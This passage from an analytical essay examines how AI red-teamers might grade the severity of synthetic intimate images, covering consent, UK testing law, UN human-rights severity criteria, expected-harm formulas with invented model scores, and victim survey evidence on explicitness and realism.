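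The US Take It Down Act, by contrast, concerns publishing such images, not making them. Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University in Canada, objects to equating deepfake pornography with misogyny and sexual harm, and questions the calls for new criminal offences. Her objection has less force against a company's own safety rule, because a model's refusal doesn't criminally punish anyone.

### Sexual images of minors

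For an image of a real child, C is always 0, because children cannot consent. But the consent rule doesn't explain why testers also treat a sexual image of an invented child as an absolute failure. The British government gives other reasons in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. Offenders often use the likenesses of real children, including existing victims, and they use synthetic images for grooming and blackmail. The images also normalise abuse, and their growing number could make it harder to identify real victims. With an absolute rule, testers don't have to establish whether a face belongs to a real child.

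Grading still has uses outside the test. The factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, put 65 per cent of the AI-generated videos it assessed in 2025 in Category A, the most severe. Such figures help police and policymakers understand what offenders are making, but a model that produces a Category C image should still fail the test.

British law makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute this material, whether or not AI produced it. An ordinary red-teaming exercise could therefore involve several offences. In November 2025, Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that companies were either legally blocked from testing for child abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers could not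 tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

Parliament responded with sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making indecent photographs of children and both new offences concerning intimate images of adults. The regulations can set conditions and fees for authorisation and make it a crime to break the conditions.

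Under these sections, a tester has the new defence only once regulations provide it and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised that both Houses would have to approve the regulations and that testing would have strict operational safeguards. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

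The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026. According to the factsheet, it targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not ordinary AI developers.

American policy has also grouped these two kinds of image together. In the request for comments that Redmiles and colleagues were answering, NIST asked how to prevent models from producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of real individuals, and did not distinguish between them by severity. The request came from a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

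Companies without authorisation can still look for weaknesses indirectly. Redmiles and colleagues recommend threat modelling, in which a team works through the ways a system might fail without making it fail. Threat modelling can show where safeguards are missing, but it can't produce a failure rate.

### Which images belong in the count

Some sexual images of real adults don't wrong anyone. Redmiles and colleagues list seven ways people might use AI to make or obtain intimate images, four of which involve intentional abuse. In the other three, a person wants a picture of herself in lingerie, a person makes an image of a partner with the partner's consent, and a user asks for an explicit image of no one in particular but receives one that resembles a real person.

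The pictures made with consent are not failures under the formula. A model can't verify consent, though, so a company may refuse these requests along with the abusive ones. If it does, it should report the refusals of consensual requests as a drawback of the policy. Otherwise a model that refuses every request involving a person will look like the best one.

Accidental lookalikes are harder to count. Redmiles and colleagues note there is no theoretical guarantee that a model won't produce them. They expect the probability to be low for any one image, but higher for people in the training data, especially celebrities. If one in 10,000 explicit images of supposedly invented adults could pass for a real person, a service that made 5 million such images a month would still produce 500 lookalikes. Model B's score of zero is therefore correct only if none of its invented adults resembles a real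 person.

A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, would best serve the consent view by reporting failures involving real people separately from explicit images of invented adults. It should also give the number of requests, because a score of zero can mean little without it. Suppose a model produces no failures in 1,000 independent requests for sexual images of adult volunteers. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, because the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is approximately 3/n when a tester sees no failures in n tries. At that rate, 2 million similar requests would yield about 6,000 images.

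### Deciding what to fix first

The main objection to an unranked count is that, like any plain failure rate, it gives engineers no order of work. Supporters can reply that a company should first fix whatever affects the most people. This requires an estimate of how often users make each kind of request and how many different people the resulting images depict. Consider a hypothetical service with three problems, all involving adults who have not consented:

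| Kind of image | Requests per month | Failure rate | Failed images | People depicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwear edits of private individuals | 400,000 | 2% | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Explicit images of private individuals | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Explicit images of celebrities | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 100 |

Ranking by failure rate alone would put explicit images of private individuals first and underwear edits last. Ranking by the number of people depicted puts the edits first, without any judgement about which images are worse. It also puts the celebrities last, although each appears in an average of 50 images a month. A company that found this unacceptable could count images instead, which would move the celebrities into second place.

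Counting people can also show who bears the risk. Redmiles and colleagues recommend separate test results for different groups, because an overall figure can hide a problem that affects only some groups. For example, an overall failure rate of 2 per cent could combine 0.4 per cent for requests about men with 3.6 per cent for an equal number of requests about women.

The developer of an online service may be able to estimate these numbers from its logs. Outside testers usually can't, and nobody has complete logs for a model that people download and run on their own computers.

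Even if the numbers were exact, the reply would still assume that everyone depicted is harmed equally. In the table, the underwear edits depict four times as many private individuals as the explicit images do. If the explicit images did more than four times as much harm to each person on average, fixing them first would prevent more harm. We can't determine the actual ratio of harm per person by counting the people depicted.

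## Grading by the expected consequences for the person

The third view grades a synthetic intimate image by how much the person it depicts is likely to suffer, which a head count leaves out. The effects may be distress, a lost job, a broken relationship or nothing at all. Explicitness and missing consent matter only if they change those effects. An explicit picture of an invented adult scores zero because it depicts no real person. An underwear edit that reaches a woman's whole office can outrank an explicit image that its maker deletes the same evening.

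### The United Nations severity test

A tester who wants to rank effects on people needs some account of what makes one effect worse than another. Companies already have one in the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles aren't legally binding, but they apply to businesses of every size. An official guide, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains the three criteria for a severe impact:

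- Scale: how grave the impact is.
- Scope: how many people it affects or will affect.
- Irremediable character: any limits on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

An impact can be severe on one criterion alone, so harm to a single person counts as severe if it is grave enough or cannot be undone.

Scope is the number of people whose rights are harmed, which for one intimate image is usually one. The size of the audience affects scale rather than scope, since a large audience can make the harm worse for the person depicted. Scope is larger when the tester assesses a whole model, which may produce images of thousands of people.

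The third criterion fits intimate images especially well. Suppose a user posts an edited picture of a colleague and 40 people save it to their phones before she finds out. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours, but a platform can't delete the saved copies. Under the guide, compensation counts only as far as it restores the person's earlier situation. A payment can replace lost wages, but it can't make her coworkers forget what they saw. Nobody can restore the certainty she had before the edit that no such picture existed.

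However, an underwear edit is as easy to copy as an explicit image. Irremediability therefore separates images that have spread from images that haven't, but it is little help in ranking two images that have spread equally far. A tester has to rank those by judging how grave their effects are.

Under the principles, a company that can't address every impact at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The guide's example is unfair dismissal, where workers who wait too long for a remedy may have moved away to find other jobs. With an intimate image, the surest time to act is before the model produces it, so this view favours blocking the image over removing it later.

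The guide separates the risks a business poses to people from the risks the business itself faces. A photo of a real teacher edited to show them in underwear is a greater risk to a person than an explicit picture of an invented adult. A company that sells software to schools may still fear the explicit picture more, because it could lose a contract over it.

None of this produces a numerical severity score. The United Nations treats the severity of an impact as relative to the company's other impacts, and asks companies to consult the people they may affect, or credible independent experts if direct consultation isn't possible. For intimate images, that would mean consulting victims and the organisations that support them.

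### What people consider when they rank online harms

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, studied how people decide that one online harm is worse than another. Over ten months they interviewed 40 experts, mostly in content moderation and platform policy, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each participant sorted 20 cards from most to least severe, with ties allowed, and explained the order. The researchers had condensed the cards from 66 rules on 11 social media platforms. The cards carried only written examples, because showing the material would have been unethical and in some cases illegal.

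Three cards covered sexual or nude content involving adults. "Adult Sexual Exploitation" included both non-consensual sexual images and sextortion (coercing someone, often by threatening to release intimate material). "Pornography" and non-sexual nudity each had a separate card. An explicit image could fall under exploitation or pornography, depending on consent.

Scheuerman and colleagues didn't publish a ranking, since they wanted to learn the reasons behind people's choices. They report that only one participant, a former deputy sheriff, considered pornography highly severe, and that a handful rated non-consensual sexual imagery as less severe than most participants did. This suggests consent mattered more to participants than nudity. But the exploitation card also included blackmail, and the cards didn't distinguish non-consensual images by how much they showed. A tester therefore can't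 use the study to decide whether an explicit edit is worse than an underwear edit.

One of the participants who rated non-consensual images as less severe said he would blame himself for sharing the pictures. That reasoning does not apply to a synthetic image of someone who never took an intimate picture.

The participants described four types of harm: physical, emotional, financial and relational (damage to reputation or relationships). One harm often leads to another. A social media user said of someone whose images circulate without consent, "It's going to harm them emotionally, it's going to harm their income".

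The researchers also identified eight "dimensions" that make a harm more or less severe, and they discuss a ninth, the medium, in their findings. The last column below shows how these dimensions apply to a red-teaming exercise.

| Dimension | Participants' views | What a tester can know |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | The target usually suffers more than a viewer | Whether the request names a target |
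| Intent | Benign motives matter more when the harm is minor | The wording of the request |
| Agency | Harm is worse if the person had no choice | What the test scenario stipulates |
| Experience | People often rate harms close to their own lives as worse | Nothing, since this concerns the rater |
| Scale | More people harmed, or more attackers, is worse | Nothing from a single image |
| Urgency | A harm that needs an immediate response is worse | Very little |
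| Vulnerability | Harm to people at greater risk is worse | Sometimes, from the scenario |
| Medium | Pictures are usually worse than text, and live video is worst | The format of the output |
| Sphere | No agreement on whether public or private harm is worse | Where the service sends the image |

Most of the nine dimensions concern the people involved and what happens to them, and explicitness is not one of the nine. A tester can learn about the people and the consequences only from the scenario or from the service around the model.

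The disagreement over whether public or private harm is more severe matters for intimate images. One expert said that sextortion is dangerous partly because it happens in private, where people don't know whom to turn to. Another said that public harassment had driven her and people she knew out of online life. The study, which Facebook partly funded, recorded the judgements of experts and users, mostly in North America and South Asia, and did not set out to measure outcomes. Survivor data might settle whether public posting leads to worse outcomes.

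Later papers mostly extend this framework. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for a companion paper, *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, and found that perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst. If that pattern holds for intimate images, scoring the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 understates the most severe harms, and values such as 1, 3, 9 and 27 would fit better. But people in different countries differed significantly on which content was worse, so one set of values may not suit a global product.

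*Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) combines the framework with other definitions of harm and notes that it rests on users' perceptions rather than observable features of content. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that existing severity scales still ignore who is affected. It proposes vulnerability as a modifier that would raise the severity of the same output for people at greater risk. For example, a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to a user who already has psychosis. Similarly, an image edited to show someone in underwear could do more damage to a teacher whose school would dismiss her than to someone whose employer would ignore it.

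### Probability times severity

The usual way to turn consequences into a score is to multiply the probability of each type of output by its severity and add the results:

expected harm per request = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ.

Here p is the probability that a request produces a given type of output, and s is the expected harm from one output of that type. The calculation is the same as for mean severity, except that each weight now represents consequences for the person. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios between severity values matter.

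Suppose a hypothetical Model G receives 1,000 requests. All the numbers below are invented, and nobody depicted has consented.

| Output | Images | Severity of each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwear edit of a private individual | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Explicit image of a celebrity | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Explicit image of a private individual | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Explicit image of an invented adult | 40 | 0 | 0 |
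| Refusal or acceptable image | 915 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 330 |

The expected harm is 330 per 1,000 requests, or 0.33 per request. The underwear edits contribute most, so an engineer would fix them first. Doubling the severity of an explicit image of a private individual from 20 to 40 would raise the total by 30 per cent to 430 and make those five images the largest item. Doubling the value for underwear edits instead would raise the total by 45 per cent to 480. Doubling any one severity value raises the total by the share that type of output already contributed.

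The same change can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose Model H produces ten underwear edits, five explicit images of celebrities and ten explicit images of private individuals. With the original values it scores 290, which is better than Model G's 330. With the value of 40, it scores 490, which is worse than Model G's 430.

Each severity value also contains probabilities of its own. The value of 5 for an underwear edit could come from these assumptions:

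- In 90 per cent of cases nobody but the maker sees the image, and the harm is 0.
- In 9 per cent of cases it circulates among people who know her, and the harm is 30.
- In 1 per cent of cases it ends up on public sites for good, and the harm is 230.

The expected harm is then 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × 230 = 5. Circulation among acquaintances, the less severe outcome, contributes slightly more to this (2.7) than permanent public posting does (2.3).

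Grading by expected consequences conflicts with United Nations guidance, under which severity must be the dominant factor and low probability alone can't justify giving a severe impact less priority. A company that followed the guidance would work first on keeping images off public sites. Taken to an extreme, that rule would put a remote chance of the worst outcome ahead of a near certainty of something almost as bad. The guidance avoids this by allowing probability to help set the order in some circumstances. One workable compromise is to sort outcomes into broad severity levels, start with the highest, and use probability to set priorities within each level.

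Testers in other fields already use severity weights. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) uses a weighted score alongside the plain attack success rate for language models. Automated judges rate the severity of each harmful answer as low, medium or high. The penalty increases with severity and with the judges' agreement, and decreases if the answer includes a disclaimer, while safe alternative answers receive credit.

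Parts of that design would work badly for intimate images. An "AI-generated" label doesn't stop colleagues from passing a picture around, and agreement among judges shows how confident a tester can be rather than how much someone suffers. Giving credit for safe answers is even harder to defend, because refusing one user doesn't help a woman whose image the model gave to another user. The United Nations likewise holds that good work elsewhere doesn't offset a failure to respect human rights.

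### Scoring the whole system

If severity depends on consequences, a model tested alone gives only part of the answer. The rest depends on who can use it, what it costs and where the images go. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, drew on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies that make AI-generated intimate images possible. Their map has 11 categories in five roles:

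- Creation: training datasets, AI models, and the apps or websites through which people use them.
- Distribution: the channels that carry the images.
- Proliferation and discovery: online communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- Infrastructure: developer platforms and critical services such as hosting and sign-on.
- Monetisation: payment processors.

Much of this system consists of ordinary commercial services. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 websites that offer such images. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google provided simple sign-on for 53. Another report found that apps with this capability had been downloaded more than 705 million times from the Apple and Google stores, with revenue of $117 million. These downloads show how easily people can get the tools, though not how many people made an abusive image.

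The Grok case shows why the interface matters. The chatbot could post its images directly in replies on X, so users could create and distribute an image in one step. On 9 January 2026, X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the underlying model in other ways.

This effect could be large under the invented values from the underwear example. Suppose two services use the same model, and each produces 200 underwear edits of private individuals a month. The first returns each image only to the user, so the expected harm is 200 × 5 = 1,000. The second posts every image publicly. If every post leads to the permanent public outcome, the expected harm is 200 × 230 = 46,000. Both services would have the same failure rate in a laboratory test of the model.

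If the second service introduces a fee and the number of images it posts falls from 200 to 40, its expected harm drops to 9,200. If the other 160 images come from a free service that returns them privately, they add 800, for a total of 10,000. If the free service posts them publicly instead, the total is back at 46,000. A test limited to the paid service would show an 80 per cent reduction in expected harm in either case.

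The map lists what to score but doesn't assign values. Ding and colleagues say more research is needed on the relationships between the technologies, including how a change in one affects the others. When one developer platform banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another platform. A tester who gave the first platform full credit for the ban would have overstated the ban's effect.

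Scoring the whole system also raises the question of who is responsible for the result, since a model developer doesn't control every app store or payment processor. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to harm should stop its own contribution and use whatever influence it has over the others involved. A company linked to the harm only through a business relationship has a duty to use its influence, but doesn't have to provide a remedy itself. The vast majority of the 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed targeted individuals, and only five explicitly targeted technology companies or developers.

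### Testers cannot observe later spread

Any figure for later spread is an estimate. If the chance that an underwear edit from Model G ends up on public sites could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and the chance of circulation among acquaintances stays at 9 per cent, the total expected harm ranges from about 296 to 606. A single score of 330 does not show that uncertainty, so a tester should publish the range.

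Some of the uncertainty disappears after the model is released. A company that runs both the model and the platform can see how often users post the model's images. Complaints also help, and the United Nations asks companies to give affected people a way to complain and to learn from patterns in the complaints. But people can complain only about images they know exist, so complaints miss hidden images and probably overrepresent those that spread widely. Estimates of consequences are therefore likely to remain weakest for images shared privately.

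### The weights are guesses

The objection to the severity values is more serious, because we can't determine from better logs how many underwear edits are as bad as one explicit image. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, argues for ranking harms without specifying how much worse one is than another. In its example, people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, but disagree about whether the two gaps are equally large.

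Evaluators can sometimes compare models using only an agreed order of severity. If a new version of Model G produces fewer images at or above every severity level than the old one, it is better under any weights that increase with severity. The order alone isn't enough to choose between Models G and H, because G produces more harmful images overall and H produces more of the worst kind.

A tester can then find the severity at which the result changes. If the other severity values stay fixed, G and H tie when an explicit image of a private individual has a severity of 28, or 5.6 times the value for an underwear edit. G is worse at lower ratios and H is worse at higher ones. People who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above or below 5.6. If they don't, the tester should report that the comparison is unresolved.

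Publishing the weights would at least let others check this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, found that one company clearly prioritised risks by likelihood and severity, but the reviewers wanted it to publish more detail about the scores. The weights would also be more credible if they were based on the outcomes victims report. Otherwise this view depends on onlookers' intuitions, much as content scales do.

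### A person who never finds out

Someone who never learns of an image can still suffer its consequences. An employer who sees it may reject her application without saying why, or acquaintances may begin to avoid her. These are financial and relational harms. The United Nations defines an adverse impact as an action that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy her human rights. The definition doesn't require her to notice, so an image could undermine her right to privacy without her knowledge. This assumes that people recognise her, which any score based on consequences has to establish first.

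Creation-only cases are harder to grade this way. If the maker keeps the image to himself and later destroys it, it may never affect the life of the woman depicted. The earlier calculation gave such cases, which made up 90 per cent of the underwear edits, a harm of zero. A defender of this view can accept that result and say the image was dangerous only because it might have leaked. Anyone who thinks the maker wronged her by creating the image will find this answer inadequate.

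A mixed score could give every non-consensual sexual image of a real person a minimum value and add the expected consequences. Model G produced 45 such images. A minimum of 1 raises its score from 330 to 375, so consequences still determine most of the result. A minimum of 10 raises it to 780, with 450 coming from the minimum, so the score depends more on the number of images than on the expected consequences for the people in them.

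## Do more explicit images do more harm?

The invented values for Model G made an explicit image of a private individual four times as bad as an underwear edit. Like most content scales, they are based on the assumption that more explicit images do more harm to the person shown. Few researchers have tested this by studying victims. In the most direct test, *Which dynamics make online child sexual abuse and cyberstalking more emotionally impactful*, Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2023) asked young adults in the United States about online abuse they had experienced before they turned 18.

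### What the survey measured

The survey firm Ipsos recruits a panel from mail addresses across the country. The researchers invited all 13,884 members aged 18 to 28, and 2,639 took part. Each person described up to two episodes in detail, which produced 2,056 episodes from before age 18. These ranged from unwanted sexual messages and stalking to the sharing of sexual images without consent.

For each episode, respondents rated how angry, afraid, sad, embarrassed, anxious, ashamed and alone they had felt at the time, and how far they had felt unable to trust people. The eight ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them into a single score for negative emotional impact. The average episode scores about 0, and on the usual scaling one unit is about one standard deviation. A negative score means an episode was less upsetting than average, not that it was harmless.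 Respondents answered "not at all" to all eight items in only 4 per cent of episodes.

The survey also recorded whether each episode involved sexually explicit pictures, which the researchers defined as showing genitals, masturbation or sex acts. It found 131 episodes that did and 1,925 that did not.

### Two results from the same data

Episodes with explicit pictures had a mean score of 0.68, compared with −0.15 for the rest. The gap of 0.83 is large and statistically significant. On its own, it would be good evidence for a severity scale based on nudity.

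The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates how much each feature of an episode adds to the score when the other features stay the same:

score = baseline + effect of episode type + effect of explicit pictures + effects of other features.

The other features included the victim's age at the time, the relationship to the perpetrator, the number of perpetrators, any threats, and earlier victimisation. In this analysis, explicit pictures added only 0.1, which was not significant. The type of episode mattered far more, and the last column of the table shows how much each type added compared with being pressured to provide an image.

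| Type of episode | Episodes | Mean score | Added in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image shared without consent | 131 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Sexual image taken or made without consent | 62 | 0.83 | 1.1 |
| Threat to share a sexual image | 81 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Pressure to provide a sexual image | 353 | −0.05 | reference |
| Stalking | 393 | −0.25 | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Unwanted sexual contact online | 700 | −0.46 | 0.1 (not significant) |
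| Voluntary contact with an older partner | 278 | −0.49 | −0.3 (not significant) |

An eighth type, commercial exchange, had 58 episodes and no significant effect.

The two results differ because they come from different comparisons. More than half of the 2,056 episodes were stalking or unwanted sexual contact, which need not involve a picture, so the simple comparison is mostly between episodes in which someone had a sexual image of the victim and episodes in which nobody did. The regression compares explicit and less explicit pictures within the same type of episode.

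A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are only two types of episode: image misuse, with a mean score of 0.8, and unwanted messages, with a mean of −0.4. Explicitness makes no difference within either type. If 90 per cent of the episodes with explicit pictures are image misuse, but only 21 per cent of the others are, the two means are

0.90 × 0.8 + 0.10 × (−0.4) = 0.68

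0.21 × 0.8 + 0.79 × (−0.4) ≈ −0.15.

These means match the survey's, even though explicitness adds no harm in this example. The real mix of episodes was more complicated, but the example shows that a gap of 0.83 could arise even if explicit pictures were no worse.

Finkelhor and colleagues suggest that losing control of an image, or feeling betrayed, may have mattered more to victims than what the image showed. This fits Bates's interviews, in which women also described a loss of control.

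### How far to trust the regression

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove there is no effect. The researchers published no standard errors, but their other results allow a rough estimate of the precision. Any threat added 0.4 to the score, and this effect was not significant at the 5 per cent level, so its standard error must have been about 0.2 or more. If the estimate for explicit pictures was equally imprecise, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.5. The upper end is nearly half the effect of sharing an image without consent.

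Detecting a small effect also takes a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each group, which is 64 for a difference of 0.5 and 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. The survey had at most 131 explicit episodes, and the regression may have used far fewer, since it covered only 747 of the 2,056 episodes. Most of the loss probably came from including the perpetrator's gender, because the genders of both victim and perpetrator were known for only 762 episodes. Cases with an unknown perpetrator are therefore likely to be missing from the regression, and these matter to a tester because a stranger can make a synthetic image of anyone whose photograph is online.

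Explicitness also partly overlaps with episode type. The regression could not have separated the two if every misused image had been explicit, but at least 143 of the 274 episodes in the three types of image misuse did not involve pictures that counted as explicit. Some of those 143 may have involved no picture, because the question about threats also covered perpetrators who only claimed to have one.

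The survey's yes-or-no question about explicitness was crude. Under the researchers' definition, an underwear picture and a topless picture would both count as not explicit, while a nude photograph and a violent sexual scene would both count as explicit. The survey therefore can't show whether a topless edit is worse than an underwear edit, or whether the top level of a content scale is worse than the level below it. Finkelhor and colleagues acknowledge that the question may not have been sensitive enough, and note that some pictures of sexual acts that counted as explicit may not have shown genitals.

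Some respondents were recalling events from more than ten years earlier. Random mistakes in remembering what a picture showed would tend to shrink the estimated effect of explicitness towards zero. But people who had been more distressed might remember the picture as more explicit than it was, which would inflate the estimate.

The effects of 1.1 also need careful interpretation, because the reference type, pressure to provide an image, included cases in which the victim never sent one. *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* (Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn, 2022), an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that 10.3 per cent of participants had experienced this pressure, but only 1.6 per cent had provided an image as a result. The regression therefore shows that the misuse of a sexual image upset people much more than pressure that usually produced no image. It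 does not compare images made with and without consent, so testers can't use it to decide how much weight to give consent itself.

The study has two further limitations as evidence about synthetic images of adults. All the victims were minors at the time, and an adult may have different worries, such as losing a job. The survey also didn't separate synthetic images from authentic ones. It used one question about whether anyone had "taken or made" a sexual picture without permission, which the researchers meant to include deepfakes. The survey ran in November and December 2021, before image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available, so few of those 62 episodes are likely to have involved AI.

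### Comparing only episodes with images

Finkelhor, Turner and colleagues (2023) avoided one of these problems in a companion paper, *Child sexual abuse images and youth produced images*, by leaving out episodes that involved no sexual image. They sorted 369 image episodes from the same survey by who had made the picture and what happened to it, and used the same emotional impact score.

| Type of image abuse | Episodes | Mean score |
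|---|---|---|
| Made by an adult without consent | 55 | 0.62 |
| Made by another young person without consent | 69 | 0.54 |
| Made by the victim, then misused by another young person | 87 | 0.88 |
| Made by the victim, then misused by an adult | 111 | 0.69 |
| Made by the victim and given to an adult, with no further misuse | 47 | −0.50 |

"Misused" here means that someone shared the picture without consent or threatened to. The researchers still classed the last group as exploitation, because of an illegal age difference or because the victim received something in exchange.

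Images made by adults, the traditional focus of police and the COPINE scale, did not score higher than the other types. The largest contrast is among pictures the victims had made themselves, which had a mean score of −0.50 if nobody misused them and 0.69 or 0.88 if somebody did. Since the victims made all of these pictures, who made them can't explain the difference. Explicitness might, because the typology doesn't record it, and the groups also differ in age and in how the victims knew the perpetrator. Still, the pattern suggests that a scale based only on content would miss much of what upset people.

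### Other studies, including studies of adults

*Life impact following childhood Image-Based Sexual Abuse victimization* (Colburn, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey by some of the same researchers, examined explicitness among other characteristics of 4,205 incidents. Its abstract links lasting impact to a younger age, longer duration and the non-consensual taking or sharing of images, but does not mention explicitness. This only weakly supports the earlier result, because an abstract may not list every finding.

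The larger survey shares some of the same weaknesses. Finkelhor, Colburn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Youth-Produced Images Are the Majority of Child Sexual Abuse Materials* that it recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and was not designed to be nationally representative. For their own analysis, they removed 727 incidents that involved no actual image or video. An analysis of all 4,205 incidents could therefore confuse the effect of explicit content with the effect of an image existing at all.

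Finkelhor, Turner and colleagues (2024) followed up with 154 members of the original panel in *Persisting Concerns About Image Exposure Among Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Exploitation*. They did not test explicitness, but they warned clinicians and parents against making assumptions about how severe an episode was.

Studies that compare adult victims by how explicit their images were are hard to find. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, but they mainly studied how common the abuse is and how it affects different groups. *Gender Split in Victim Harm & Penalties from Nonconsensual Image Sharing*, an experiment on public attitudes, tested factors other than explicitness. Each of its 290 participants read one of four scenarios, which differed in whether the victim had agreed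 to the original photographs and whether she had angered the perpetrator. Female participants favoured longer jail sentences and higher fines when the victim had not agreed to the photographs.

The closest thing to contrary evidence is a research review, *The frequency, nature, impact and coping strategies of nonconsensual intimate image dissemination*. It found that many victims faced further harassment and abuse, particularly when nude or sexual content appeared on pornographic or dating sites. This could mean that explicit images lead to more harm, but the finding does not separate the effect of what an image shows from the effect of where it is posted. A woman whose clothed photograph appears on a dating site beside her phone number may also face harassment.

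### What this means for scales that follow nudity

This evidence gives little support for the claim that victims suffer more from explicit images than from underwear edits, though a scale can rank explicit images higher for other reasons. If explicitness adds as little harm as the regression suggests, an explicit image of a private individual should not count four times as much as an underwear edit. That ratio can determine which of two models looks worse, as it did for Models G and H.

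Testers can't get the correct ratio from the survey, though, because its emotional impact score has no true zero. An episode that scores 0.8 isn't twice as bad as one that scores 0.4. Testers can use the score to check the order of the levels on a scale, and perhaps to compare the sizes of the steps between them, but not to set a weight of 4 or 20.

One good reply from defenders of content scales is that the regression may leave out some of the harm explicit images cause. Perpetrators may be more likely to threaten someone with a picture, or to pass it around, if it is explicit. Explicitness would then cause harm by changing what type of episode occurs, and a regression that compares only episodes of the same type would miss this effect. Some of the original gap of 0.83 could therefore be a real result of explicit content, which a tester would have to count when predicting what users will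 do with an image. Nobody has shown that explicit images are misused more often for this reason, but the survey doesn't rule it out.

Defenders of grading by explicitness can also point out that the survey's score covers only emotions at the time. An employer might overlook an edited swimsuit picture but dismiss someone over an explicit one, and the survey would not have captured that. A company may also grade explicitness for good reasons unrelated to victims, as long as it doesn't present the grades as a measure of harm to the person depicted.

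The explanation based on betrayal may also apply less well to synthetic images. Victims had made the pictures themselves in about 74 per cent of the image episodes in the typology, and many had trusted someone who then misused the pictures. If a stranger alters a woman's photograph, she never gave him an intimate picture, so there may be no trust to betray. What he made her appear to do could then matter more to her. But she might be just as distressed by an edit showing her in underwear as by a more explicit one, because he had no right to alter her picture at all. To find out, researchers would need to ask adult victims of synthetic images what the images showed, using several levels of explicitness, and compare people whose images had been used in similar ways.

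## Does realism make the harm worse?

A judge can estimate realism, like explicitness, from the image alone. A convincing fake is worse than a clumsy one for some kinds of harm. For example, a manager who believes an employee posed for explicit pictures may dismiss her. But colleagues who know a picture is fake can still pass it around and laugh at it, and she still has to sit in meetings with them.

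A simple formula separates these two routes to harm:

expected harm = h + b × P.

Here h is the harm of being sexualised and humiliated, b is the extra harm if viewers believe the image, and P is the probability that they do, which realism raises. If b is much larger than h, a tester should give crude images far less weight than convincing ones. If h is much larger than b, realism hardly matters. Nobody seems to have measured h or b for synthetic intimate images, but there is some evidence about both.

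### What victims of synthetic images describe

*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. In June 2024, the researchers interviewed 25 Australian adults from a survey panel by video, for 48 minutes on average. Fifteen were victims of manipulated sexual images, or of threats to make or share them, and ten were perpetrators.

Much of what the victims described also appears in research on authentic images. They reported anxiety, depression, shame, strained relationships and a lasting loss of control over copies they could not trace. Some feared exposure without knowing whether anyone had shared an image. One woman, whom the researchers call Stella, drank heavily. Another, Kim, gave up social media and group chats and received threats that someone would come to her workplace.

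In several accounts, the harm depended on other people believing the image was real. Someone put synthetic images of a woman called Taylor on a fake page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side hustle. Ashanti worried about what an employer's background check might turn up. She also feared that men who believed such an image was real would assume she was sexually available and act on that assumption.

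Flynn and colleagues identify having to prove that the images are false as a burden distinctive of synthetic images. The victim of a convincing fake has to show that something never happened, which the victim of a leaked authentic photograph does not. Stella didn't want to explain herself to a male police officer and couldn't see how the police would establish that the body wasn't hers. Emilia said she had to sort the matter out while "no one knew that it was a fake photo".

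According to Stella, the man who sent her the images made this worse by insisting that they really showed her and that nobody else would be able to tell. The researchers call this gaslighting, manipulation that makes someone doubt her own judgement. By contrast, Rini and Cohen's politician could expect people to believe him when he had to deny an absurd video.

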